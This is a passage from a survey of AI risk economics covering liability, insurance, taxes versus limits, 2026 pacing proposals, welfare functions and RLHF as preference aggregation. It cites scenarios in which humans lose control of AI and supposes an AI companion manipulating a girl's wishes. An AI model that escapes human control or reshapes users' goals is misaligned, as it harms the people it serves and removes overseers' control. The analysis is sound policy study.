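Suppose the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 million dollars of damage and a 0.01 percent chance of causing 10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 1 billion dollars, of which the firm expects to pay 50 million. A court would have to award 9.5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident to make up the remaining 950 million. That is 95 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional,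 so Weil's scheme would probably need new legislation.

Punitive damages also stop working for the largest risks. If the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance, the damages would have to be 950 billion dollars, nearly twice what the firm is worth. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, which is the same problem a regulator faces. A developer might also prevent small accidents without making the large one less likely, so Weil would make the damages depend on how much the measures against the small accident also reduce the large risk. The scheme does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

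### Insurance and state backing

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they could pay damages larger than their own wealth. Developers would then pay premiums now for losses that might occur much later. Because insurers would have to pay claims, they would have a reason to inspect developers and charge less to those with safer practices.

Insurers have limited wealth too. American property and casualty insurers have combined capital of roughly 1 trillion dollars. If they used all of it to insure one developer, a fair premium for the 1 percent risk would be 10 billion dollars a year, a tenth of the expected harm. A fair premium for extinction risk is zero, because no insurer would ever have to pay. Insurers may also not want to offer this coverage. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate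 policies.

Some proposals therefore involve the state, following the example of nuclear power. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and after an accident all the operators together would pay up to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. Cristian Trout has argued for a similar arrangement for AI. It would guarantee quick compensation for medium-sized disasters, but the developer would not pay for harm beyond the cap, so the cap works as a subsidy for catastrophic risks.

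In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee that rises with the risk. Experts, including some who work for the developers, would estimate that risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. The fee is a Pigouvian tax. It can cover the risk of extinction, which private insurance can't, but only if the experts' estimates are reasonably accurate.

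### Testing, approval and optimistic developers

In the January 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough on its own. With testing alone, a developer that bears little of the harm may still release a system after a bad result. With approval alone, the regulator can block a release but has little information about when to do so. When testing costs little, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if the developer can't pay for all the harm. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* presents these results as a case against relying on any single measure, such as banning risky uses or requiring trials like those for new drugs.

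The May 2026 version recommends the two-stage policy described earlier, testing followed by approval, and is much less favourable to liability. It argues that liability can fail when a developer thinks a disaster is less likely than society does. Suppose a release would earn a developer 10 billion dollars, and society puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 2 percent, an expected loss of 20 billion. If the developer puts the chance at 0.5 percent, it expects to pay only 5 billion, so it releases the system even though it is liable for all the damage and rich enough to pay.

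If the regulator knew that the developer underestimated the expected harm by a factor of four, she could quadruple the damages. But with the same multiple, a developer that shared society's view would expect to pay 80 billion dollars for 20 billion of expected harm and would abandon useful products. A developer that saw no risk would ignore any multiple. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because each would claim to be pessimistic if that lowered its bill.

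A tax set in advance at society's estimate of the harm does better, but it still gets the size of the test wrong. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it wants to test on too many people. With testing and approval, the regulator sets the number of testers and doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a tax could achieve the same if it confiscated all revenue whenever the developer departed from the best plan. Such a tax works as a limit, so their result counts only against taxes at a constant rate per user.

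Their model judges every outcome by society's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the approval process delays a harmless product. Testing also helps only if an early release can be undone. When it can't, the best policy in the model is to approve or refuse based on what is already known. They accept that liability works well where developers know far more than regulators and the two hardly disagree about the danger. This fairly describes many ordinary products, but not frontier AI.

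### Prices and quantities

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard analysis of taxes and limits. A regulator who knew everything could reach the same result with either. When she is unsure how much an activity is worth to companies, a tax fixes what they pay for each unit but leaves the amount of activity uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount.

Suppose developers value the first unit of computing power at 10 and each further unit at 1 less, so the marginal value of an amount *q* is 10 − *q*. The marginal harm is 4*q*. The best amount is 2, which the regulator can achieve with a limit of 2 or a tax of 8 per unit. If each unit turns out to be worth 2 more than the regulator expected, the best amount rises to 2.4. Developers still use 2 under the limit, which is 0.4 too little, but they use 4 under the tax, which is 1.6 too much. The error under the tax is four times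 as large, and because the loss grows with the square of the error, the loss is 16 times as large.

If the value instead falls by 4 with each unit and the harm rises by only 1, the results reverse. A tax of 2 leads developers to use 2.5 units, close to the best amount of 2.4, and the limit wastes 16 times as much as the tax. With *b* for the slope of the value, *d* for the slope of the harm and σ² for the variance of the regulator's error, the advantage of a tax is

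$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(b-d)}{2b^2}$$

Economists often favour a tax on carbon dioxide because one year's emissions barely change the harm from another tonne. AI is a better candidate for a limit if the danger rises steeply beyond some level of capability. But a constant limit on computing power doesn't hold the danger constant. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers under the same limit will have nine times as much effective computing power after two years. The regulator could tighten the limit every year, or cap the risk itself if she had a way to measure it.

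### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most of the limits under discussion in 2026 aim to "pace" frontier AI, that is, to slow its development without stopping it for good. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, sets out four options for the US government:

| Rule | Example | What outsiders would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains or improves a frontier model |
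| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | What each company uses its chips for |
| Older models for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago | Which models assist researchers |
| Cap on risk | 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The second rule would leave about 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. Companies might pass off capability research as safety research, and an inspector could rarely prove it. The AI Futures Project would therefore make them publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that also benefited its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

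The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option in principle, because it slows companies only where slowing makes them safer. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. With a cap of 1 percent a month, three companies at the cap would together run a risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. *How to pace the US frontier* contrasts this with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits based on shares of computing power are harder to abuse, but they slow progress mostly in the early stages, when progress is least dangerous.

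A US slowdown could also let China catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and methods. That year is the time available for its domestic proposals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that spending on risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two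 of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. In November, he followed up with principles for AI legislation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei presents the five elements of these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of other laws.

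Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic, whatever its motives. This is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the pace, but the present pace may still be unsafe.

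### When a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A government that adopted the risk cap would want to promise that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the slowdown won't last long enough for a rival to take the lead. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

He uses the 18-month scenario from his other papers, in which humans have a 75 percent chance of losing control. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so development may last 30 months. The hazard ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each.

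Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. At that rate humanity would have about a 6 percent chance of keeping control for a single month. Researchers must halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. Gan takes as his standard the same productivity as before, at which a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. At this "fitted" productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety could halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. If research is less productive, it needs proportionally longer. The lowest productivity at which the work fits into 30 months, as a share of the fitted value, is

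$$a=\frac{\ln(57)}{0.236\times 30}\approx 0.57$$

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly fall in the logarithm of the hazard. Below 57 percent of the fitted productivity, no policy can keep both promises. Even at 57 percent the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI, so a real policy needs more.

Gan offers a plan that works at a productivity of 69 percent. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. Its stock of chips meanwhile grows fourfold, so it can then carry out the original 18 months of development with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

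The policy reduces the value of five years of service to customers by 13 percent. The company serves nobody for the first two and a half years, but the loss is small because Gan expects the later years to be worth far more, with better models running on many more chips. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as the fitted value, another version of the policy reduces the five-year value by only 4.1 percent, with the same 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

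Weitzman's choice applies here too, since a ceiling fixes the danger but lets the delay vary, while minimum shares of computing power do the reverse. The version of the ceiling that Gan simulates delays development by 25 months instead of 12 if productivity is half the fitted value. Minimum shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research turned out to be useless, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model.

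Gan acknowledges that the 18 months, the 75 percent and the fall to 40 percent are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Nobody has measured them. His lower limit of 57 percent depends on how fast research reduces the hazard, but not on the 75 percent, because he adjusts the ceiling to match the risk. If half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to later ones, his workable policy requires higher productivity than the fitted value. He also assumes that the company obeys and that assessors can measure the hazard.

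The ceiling limits total risk less than it seems to. A hazard of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk. The 8 percent figure comes from a policy that keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator who cares about total risk would do better to cap it directly, although she would still face the same deadline.

### The laws in force in late 2026

Existing laws are much weaker than any of these instruments. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of 70 billion dollars, the maximum is 2.1 billion dollars, compared with 100 billion dollars of expected harm in the earlier example. The fine is a penalty for breaking the rules and can't exceed the cap however large the damage,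 so it can't serve as a Pigouvian tax.

Some of the Act's rules are closer to a limit on development. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to audit a model and can have it restricted or withdrawn. This resembles the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, except that developers don't need approval before releasing a model.

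US policy relies more on liability after the fact. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the section of Executive Order 14409 on new AI models gives federal officials no authority to require a licence or advance approval.

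One proposed US framework would make developers submit new models to a federal testing centre before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the centre couldn't block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore do little to hold back releases.

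## What it means to align AI with social welfare

Anyone who designs taxes, liability rules or limits on development to push companies towards what is best for society has to say what that is, and so does a developer who wants an AI system itself to pursue social welfare. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two aims that writers on AI alignment often treat as one. In direct alignment, an AI system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on other people. In social alignment, its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

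In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on his social network. The model succeeds, but it also makes politics much more polarised. If Mark is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the same system, with the same effects, is serving him perfectly, and only social alignment has failed.

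### Why direct alignment is not enough

To achieve direct alignment, a developer must work out what the operator wants, convey it to the system and get the system to carry it out. Progress on any of these steps helps the operator, whether that is a doctor or a swindler. Suppose Mark's model earns him 100 million dollars a year and costs everyone else 300 million. If better engineering doubles both effects, he gains another 100 million and society's net loss grows from 200 to 400 million.

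Competition doesn't close this gap, as the models of racing developers showed. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that even in a competitive market, a small cut in AI capacity across all firms can raise human welfare.

Korinek and Balwit consider an AI system socially aligned if it strikes the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose. Such a system can still harm some people. A company that improves its AI takes customers from its rivals, for example, and most societies allow that. In their ideal case, society has a complete ranking of outcomes and operates the AI itself, so only direct alignment remains to be solved. A perfectly altruistic operator could take society's place, but if she misjudged what other people want, she would impose her own view on them.

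### Three ways to add up welfare

A social welfare function supplies such a ranking. It takes the wellbeing of each person, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and returns a single score *W*. The main forms are

$$W_{\text{utilitarian}}=\sum_i u_i\qquad W_{\text{prioritarian}}=\sum_i f(u_i)\qquad W_{\text{maximin}}=\min_i u_i$$

A utilitarian planner adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight. A prioritarian planner applies a function *f* to each person's wellbeing before adding. This function rises more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. A maximin planner considers only the wellbeing of the worst-off person.

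Suppose two people have incomes of 100 and 10, and a government can deploy an AI system in one of two ways.

| | Incomes | Total | Product | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 and 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Deployment X | 200 and 10 | 210 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Deployment Y | 110 and 20 | 130 | 2,200 | 20 |

Total income is higher under X, which doubles the richer person's income. Y doubles the poorer person's income and raises the richer person's by 10 percent, so it scores slightly higher on the sum of logarithms, which ranks options in the same order as the product of incomes. Y also ranks higher under maximin. Maximin rates X no better than today, even though X makes one person much richer and nobody poorer, so some economists break ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

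The sum of the logarithms of people's incomes can express two different views. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, a utilitarian will use this sum. If wellbeing rises in proportion to income, a prioritarian may use it to favour the poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that only the second view contains a principled aversion to unequal wellbeing. New evidence about how income affects wellbeing could change the utilitarian's formula, but it wouldn't change the prioritarian's reason for helping the poor.

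Defenders of X can reply that the government should maximise total income and then redistribute it. If the richer person hands over 30 after X, the incomes are 170 and 40, and both people are better off than under Y. This works only if the transfer takes place. In the 1930s, Nicholas Kaldor proposed approving any change whose winners *could* compensate the losers. The standard objection is that the possibility of compensation doesn't help people who never receive it.

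### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the utilitarian form in 1955. He assumed that the planner and every individual maximise expected utility, and that the planner respects unanimous preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains that, under these assumptions, the planner must be utilitarian and maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities.

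A planner who uses a formula other than a sum of utilities can overrule a choice that everyone affected prefers. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 4 and the other zero. Each expects 2, so both prefer the toss to a guaranteed 1.5 each. A prioritarian planner who adds the square roots of their utilities gets 2 however the coin lands and 2.45 from the guaranteed option, so she overrules them both. A planner who adds the utilities themselves gets 4 from the toss and 3 from the guaranteed option, so she chooses the toss.

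The main objection, which Amartya Sen pressed especially hard, is that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles and may not measure wellbeing. Suppose a woman would accept a certain 100 dollars in place of an even chance of 50 or 200. A logarithmic utility function fits her choice, but perhaps she would enjoy every dollar equally and simply dislikes uncertainty. If so, the sum of people's logarithmic utilities reflects their caution as well as their wellbeing, and the theorem gives no reason to call that sum utilitarian.

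*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) finds that if Harsanyi's theorem and a similar theorem for a different kind of utility both hold in the same setting, the two kinds of utility must coincide. At least one of Harsanyi's axioms is therefore much stronger than it looks, and a critic can reject it. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, so someone still has to decide how one person's utility compares with another's.

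The argument also fails when people disagree about probabilities, as they do about AI. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to allow a race in which the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 12. If each is 80 percent sure of winning, each expects to gain 5.6, so both are in favour. But together they are certain to lose 2. A planner has to either approve this combined loss or overrule both countries.

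AI researchers have nevertheless used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this argument and disputes it on practical, political and foundational grounds. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures how much welfare is lost, relative to the utilitarian optimum, when developers train a model on people's stated preferences.

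### One number for inequality and extinction

According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), economists doing applied work usually get the planner's utility by averaging the utilities that describe people's choices under risk. The risk aversion γ in those utilities therefore also determines how much the planner dislikes inequality. If one person has ten times the income of another, an extra dollar is worth $10^{\gamma}$ times as much to the poorer one. The table shows this ratio next to Jones's cutoffs for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent and leaves mortality unchanged.

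| Risk aversion γ | Weight on a dollar for the poorer person | Largest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 10 | 35% |
| 2 | 100 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.9% |

A planner who wants the weight to be 100 must refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction, and one who would accept a 30 percent risk must use a weight of little more than 10. As long as the value of a year of life stays at 6, the model cannot represent someone who favours strong redistribution and also wants to take large risks for growth, though a person might reasonably hold both views.

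Economists can separate the two judgements by adding a second parameter. One prioritarian method transforms each person's lifetime utility before summing. If the transformation is a square root and death still has a utility of zero, the planner cares more about inequality at any value of γ. But her cutoff for extinction risk also falls, from 35 to 19 percent at γ = 1.01, so the separation is incomplete. She will also sometimes go against a preference that everyone shares, as in the coin toss.

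The other method deals with risk first. The economist uses γ to calculate the guaranteed level of consumption each person would accept in place of her uncertain future, then combines these levels across people using a separate measure of inequality aversion, η. With γ = 1.01 and η = 2, a dollar for the poorer person counts 100 times as much as a dollar for the richer one, yet a society of people with identical prospects still accepts a 35 percent risk.

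This planner has trouble keeping to her plans. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. She prefers tossing a coin to handing the dose to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. Many people agree with her, and Peter Diamond used such a case in 1967 against Harsanyi, whose planner is indifferent between the two. But once the coin has landed, giving the dose to the winner leaves the other patient no chance, so by her own rule she should toss again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the definition of social welfare under uncertainty "still a matter of bafflement".

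### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up market output, so X would rank higher by GDP on the figures above. A rise in national income shows a rise in welfare only under strict assumptions, most notably that society already distributes income in the best way.

GDP also tends to give free goods zero weight, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note. If a free AI tutor replaces lessons that cost $2,000 a year, measured spending on tuition falls by $2,000 even if the pupil learns more. They suggest using large online choice experiments to find out how much money people would want in return for giving up a free service.

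The answers are hard to add up. A person may accept a small payment to give up one chatbot because she can use another, but want a much larger one to give up both. She may want 50 dollars to leave a social network that her friends use, yet be glad if it closed for everyone. The experiments also miss harm to people who don't use the service, which was the problem with Mark's model. Richer people can also demand more money, so a simple total gives their preferences more weight.

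Some losses, such as the loss of satisfying work, don't involve a product. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares 417 occupations and finds that the jobs most exposed to automation in 2013 tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. That pattern weakens or even reverses in exposure data from 2023, after language models arrived. If AI replaces a teacher who loved her work and the state makes up her salary, she loses that work but her income doesn't fall.

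Equivalent income is meant to count such losses using people's own preferences. The economist picks a reference situation, such as having worthwhile work, and asks what income in that situation would be as good for a person as her actual life. Suppose Ann has an income of $40,000 and no job, and would give up $15,000 to have worthwhile work. Her equivalent income is $25,000. Ben has an income of $30,000 and a job he likes, so his equivalent income is $30,000, and Ann counts as worse off.

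The weakness of equivalent income is that the choice of reference can change who counts as worse off. Suppose Ben would give up his job for an extra 5,000 dollars a year. If the reference is having no job, his equivalent income is 35,000 and Ann's is 40,000, so Ben now counts as worse off. A planner who gives priority to the worse off would then help a different person, even though nothing about Ann or Ben has changed.

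Surveys of subjective wellbeing avoid this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. They can pick up differences that income misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that retirement often makes people happier, while losing a job involuntarily tends to make them less happy, though neither group is working. But two people may mean different things by a 7, and people who get used to hardship may report more satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest. The scale also doesn't show which score, if any, is as bad as being dead, so a planner can't use it to compare a rise from 7 to 8 with a 1 percent risk of human extinction.

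### Having enough

O'Neill and colleagues reject maximising output as an aim, however well economists measure it. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. In their view, AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth too, perhaps at humanity's expense. They want to replace optimising with "satisficing", or meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any goal to the extreme. They use Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a set of social minimums and environmental ceilings, as a guide. They would cap the energy or computing power that AI uses, turn the main laboratories into non-profits and favour AI tools over systems that act on their own.

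If the minimum income in the earlier example is 15, Y succeeds and X fails, and the extra 90 that X gives the richer person does not count. If the minimum is 25, both fail, and the planner needs a rule for comparing shortfalls. She also needs a rule for risk, because if no gain can make up for missing a minimum, even a one-in-a-million chance of missing it would rule out a policy.

The weakest part of O'Neill and colleagues' argument is the claim that a growth economy leads to an AI that pursues growth, which they support with analogies but no model. Developers train AI systems to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. The case against competition for profit is stronger because it agrees with models in which developers race each other. But governments can also race for military reasons, and making laboratories non-profit wouldn't stop them.

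Their claim that extra income does little for people whose needs are met also matters for weighing AI's benefits against catastrophic risk, because it amounts to a high γ, or a low ceiling on utility. Anyone who accepts it should be unwilling to risk extinction for faster growth in rich countries, but might accept that risk for longer lives.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes measuring value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The measure accounts for who benefits, and above all, gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below a critical threshold. Ruan leaves the formal theory and the numbers for later, so for now the measure can't rank two policies if one is better for health and the other for independence.

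Ruan's best point is that an AI system can shape what people want while it is serving them. Suppose a girl hopes to become a surgeon, and her AI companion persuades her to be content with watching videos. Her new wish is easy to satisfy, and if asked, she may rate her satisfaction 9 out of 10. The result could count as a success by choice experiments, equivalent income and satisfaction surveys.

### Rights as limits on the sum

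One response is to forbid some ways of raising welfare, such as manipulating people, however much welfare they would add. Korinek and Balwit accept that the welfare functions economists commonly use may miss moral considerations other than consequences. An economist could count each violation of a right as a large loss of welfare, but it is hard to say how large. She could instead maximise welfare only among the options that violate no rights.

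Suppose an AI service is worth 1 dollar to each of 2 billion people and will kill 100 people. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, the benefit is 2 billion dollars and the loss is 1 billion, so the service passes a cost-benefit test. If the victims will be a random 100 of the users, each user faces a one in 20 million risk of death, which is worth 50 cents to avoid, and most would probably accept that risk in exchange for the service. If the victims are 100 known people who never use the service, the total benefit and loss are the same, but hardly anyone would think it permissible to offer it.

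Extinction risk from AI falls between the two cases. The victims aren't singled out, but billions of them would never have agreed to the risk. An absolute right not to face any risk of death from other people's choices would forbid the AI, but it would also forbid aircraft from flying over houses. A defender of rights therefore has to say how large a risk is too large to impose without consent. That cutoff need not depend on γ or on the size of the gains.

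Rights are also practical because people can agree on them while disagreeing about much else. Korinek and Balwit give human rights and the EU's data protection rules as examples. They think an AI system can count as socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings society broadly agrees on, even though those rankings leave many choices open. In the example of the two incomes, Y ranks above today under all three rules, so an AI adviser could safely recommend Y over doing nothing, but it would have no such basis for choosing between X and Y.

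## Combining many people's preferences into one objective

An AI adviser that acts only on rankings society broadly agrees on would often have nothing to recommend, but a chatbot still has to answer. Most developers decide how it should answer by asking people to compare possible responses. When those people disagree, any method of combining their choices requires weighing one person's wishes against another's.

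### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company has its language model write two answers to the same prompt and asks an annotator which is better. It uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The company then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

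The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training estimates the scores from annotators' choices. If 60 percent of annotators prefer option A, the best fit gives A a lead of 0.41.

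That makes sense if A is better and the other 40 percent made a mistake. If those 40 percent want something different, the 0.41 is a compromise between two groups, and the company has combined their preferences, intentionally or not. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise.

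### When votes and welfare disagree

Suppose 60 people value answer A at 10 and B at 9, while 40 people value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins by 60 votes to 40. But total welfare is 600 with A and 940 with B, assuming a point is worth the same to everyone.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, but the poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

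People's inconsistency can help, because someone who hardly cares will often pick the answer she likes slightly less, while someone with a lot at stake rarely will. If each person in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry formula with her own values as the scores, each of the 60 who prefer A picks it only 73 percent of the time, and the other 40 almost never pick it. A then gets about 44 votes out of 100 and loses.

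B wins only because those 60 people, who prefer A, still pick B often enough. If they picked A more than five times in six, A would win again, so hiring more careful annotators could make the outcome worse. It is also hard to tell a strong preference from an even stronger one by counting votes. A person who values B 5 points more than A picks B 99.3 percent of the time, and doubling the difference can barely raise that.

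In a different group of a hundred people, 23 value A 10 points more than B and 77 value B 1 point more than A. A again gets about 44 votes, but this time A is better for total welfare, by 153 points. You can't tell the two groups apart from the vote totals alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility.

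Asking each person more than once can show how strongly people feel. Suppose the vote is 50–50. If everyone is indifferent, a person's second answer will match her first half the time, but if two camps feel strongly, it will nearly always match. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. This method would favour B in the first example, unless the 40 were much poorer than the 60.

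### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

With two answers, majority voting at least gives a clear ranking. With three or more, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of these conditions unless one person dictates the result:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete group ranking without cycles.
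- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

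Every way of training a model on people's preferences therefore gives something up:

| Training method | Closest voting rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one score to everyone's comparisons | Borda count | Independence |
| Replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, then fit a score | Copeland's rule | Independence |
| Nash learning, which trains the model to vary its answers | Maximal lotteries | A single ranking |
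| Ask for ratings or sums of money and add them up | Utilitarian sum | Arrow's restriction to rankings |
| Let the developer write the principles | Dictatorship | Everyone else's say |

The last row describes some versions of constitutional AI, in which a second model judges answers by a written list of principles. If many people help write the list, the problem of combining their views arises during drafting instead.

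### Why the score acts like a Borda count

A Borda count ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training produces the same ranking when the choices depend on "hidden context", meaning influences missing from the reward model's input, such as who made each choice. This happens because the best-fitting scores must correctly predict each answer's average success, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average.

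In the earlier example, 60 people prefer A, 40 prefer B, and all vote without noise. Adding answer C, a clumsier version of B, moves B into first place even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 40 still put A last. A therefore beats the other two answers 60 percent of the time on average, while B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, for an average of 70 percent. If C had been a clumsier version of A instead, A would have stayed first.

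Language models often produce near-copies, so the winner can depend on which answer the model paraphrased. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, but they have to decide what counts as similar. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the score. In the example with the clumsy version of B, A beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so this step would make A the winner again.

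The Borda result assumes unlimited data, evenly drawn pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It is reassuring in one case, when the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the scores then rank answers by average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested their idea on real comparisons collected by Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers then used reward models to score pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 percent of the time, while one trained on both halves did so 25.1 percent of the time.

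Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range lowered the 25.1 percent figure to 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test gives only indirect evidence about people with different values.

### When everyone agrees and the score does not

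Unlike a Borda count, a real reward model might rank answer A below answer B even if everyone prefers A, because its scores for different answers can't all be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that Bradley–Terry training, and a broad family of similar methods, can then rank an answer below one that everyone likes less. Even when one ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair of answers, these methods can fail to produce it.

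The reward model can make mistakes because it has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights. Suppose everyone prefers the shorter of two equally good answers, but longer answers win most other comparisons because they are more thorough. If the model measures thoroughness badly, it may learn to reward length and rank the longer answer higher in the first pair. Ge and colleagues show that a model can reverse a unanimous preference in this way even if a weighted sum fits each person's own ranking perfectly.

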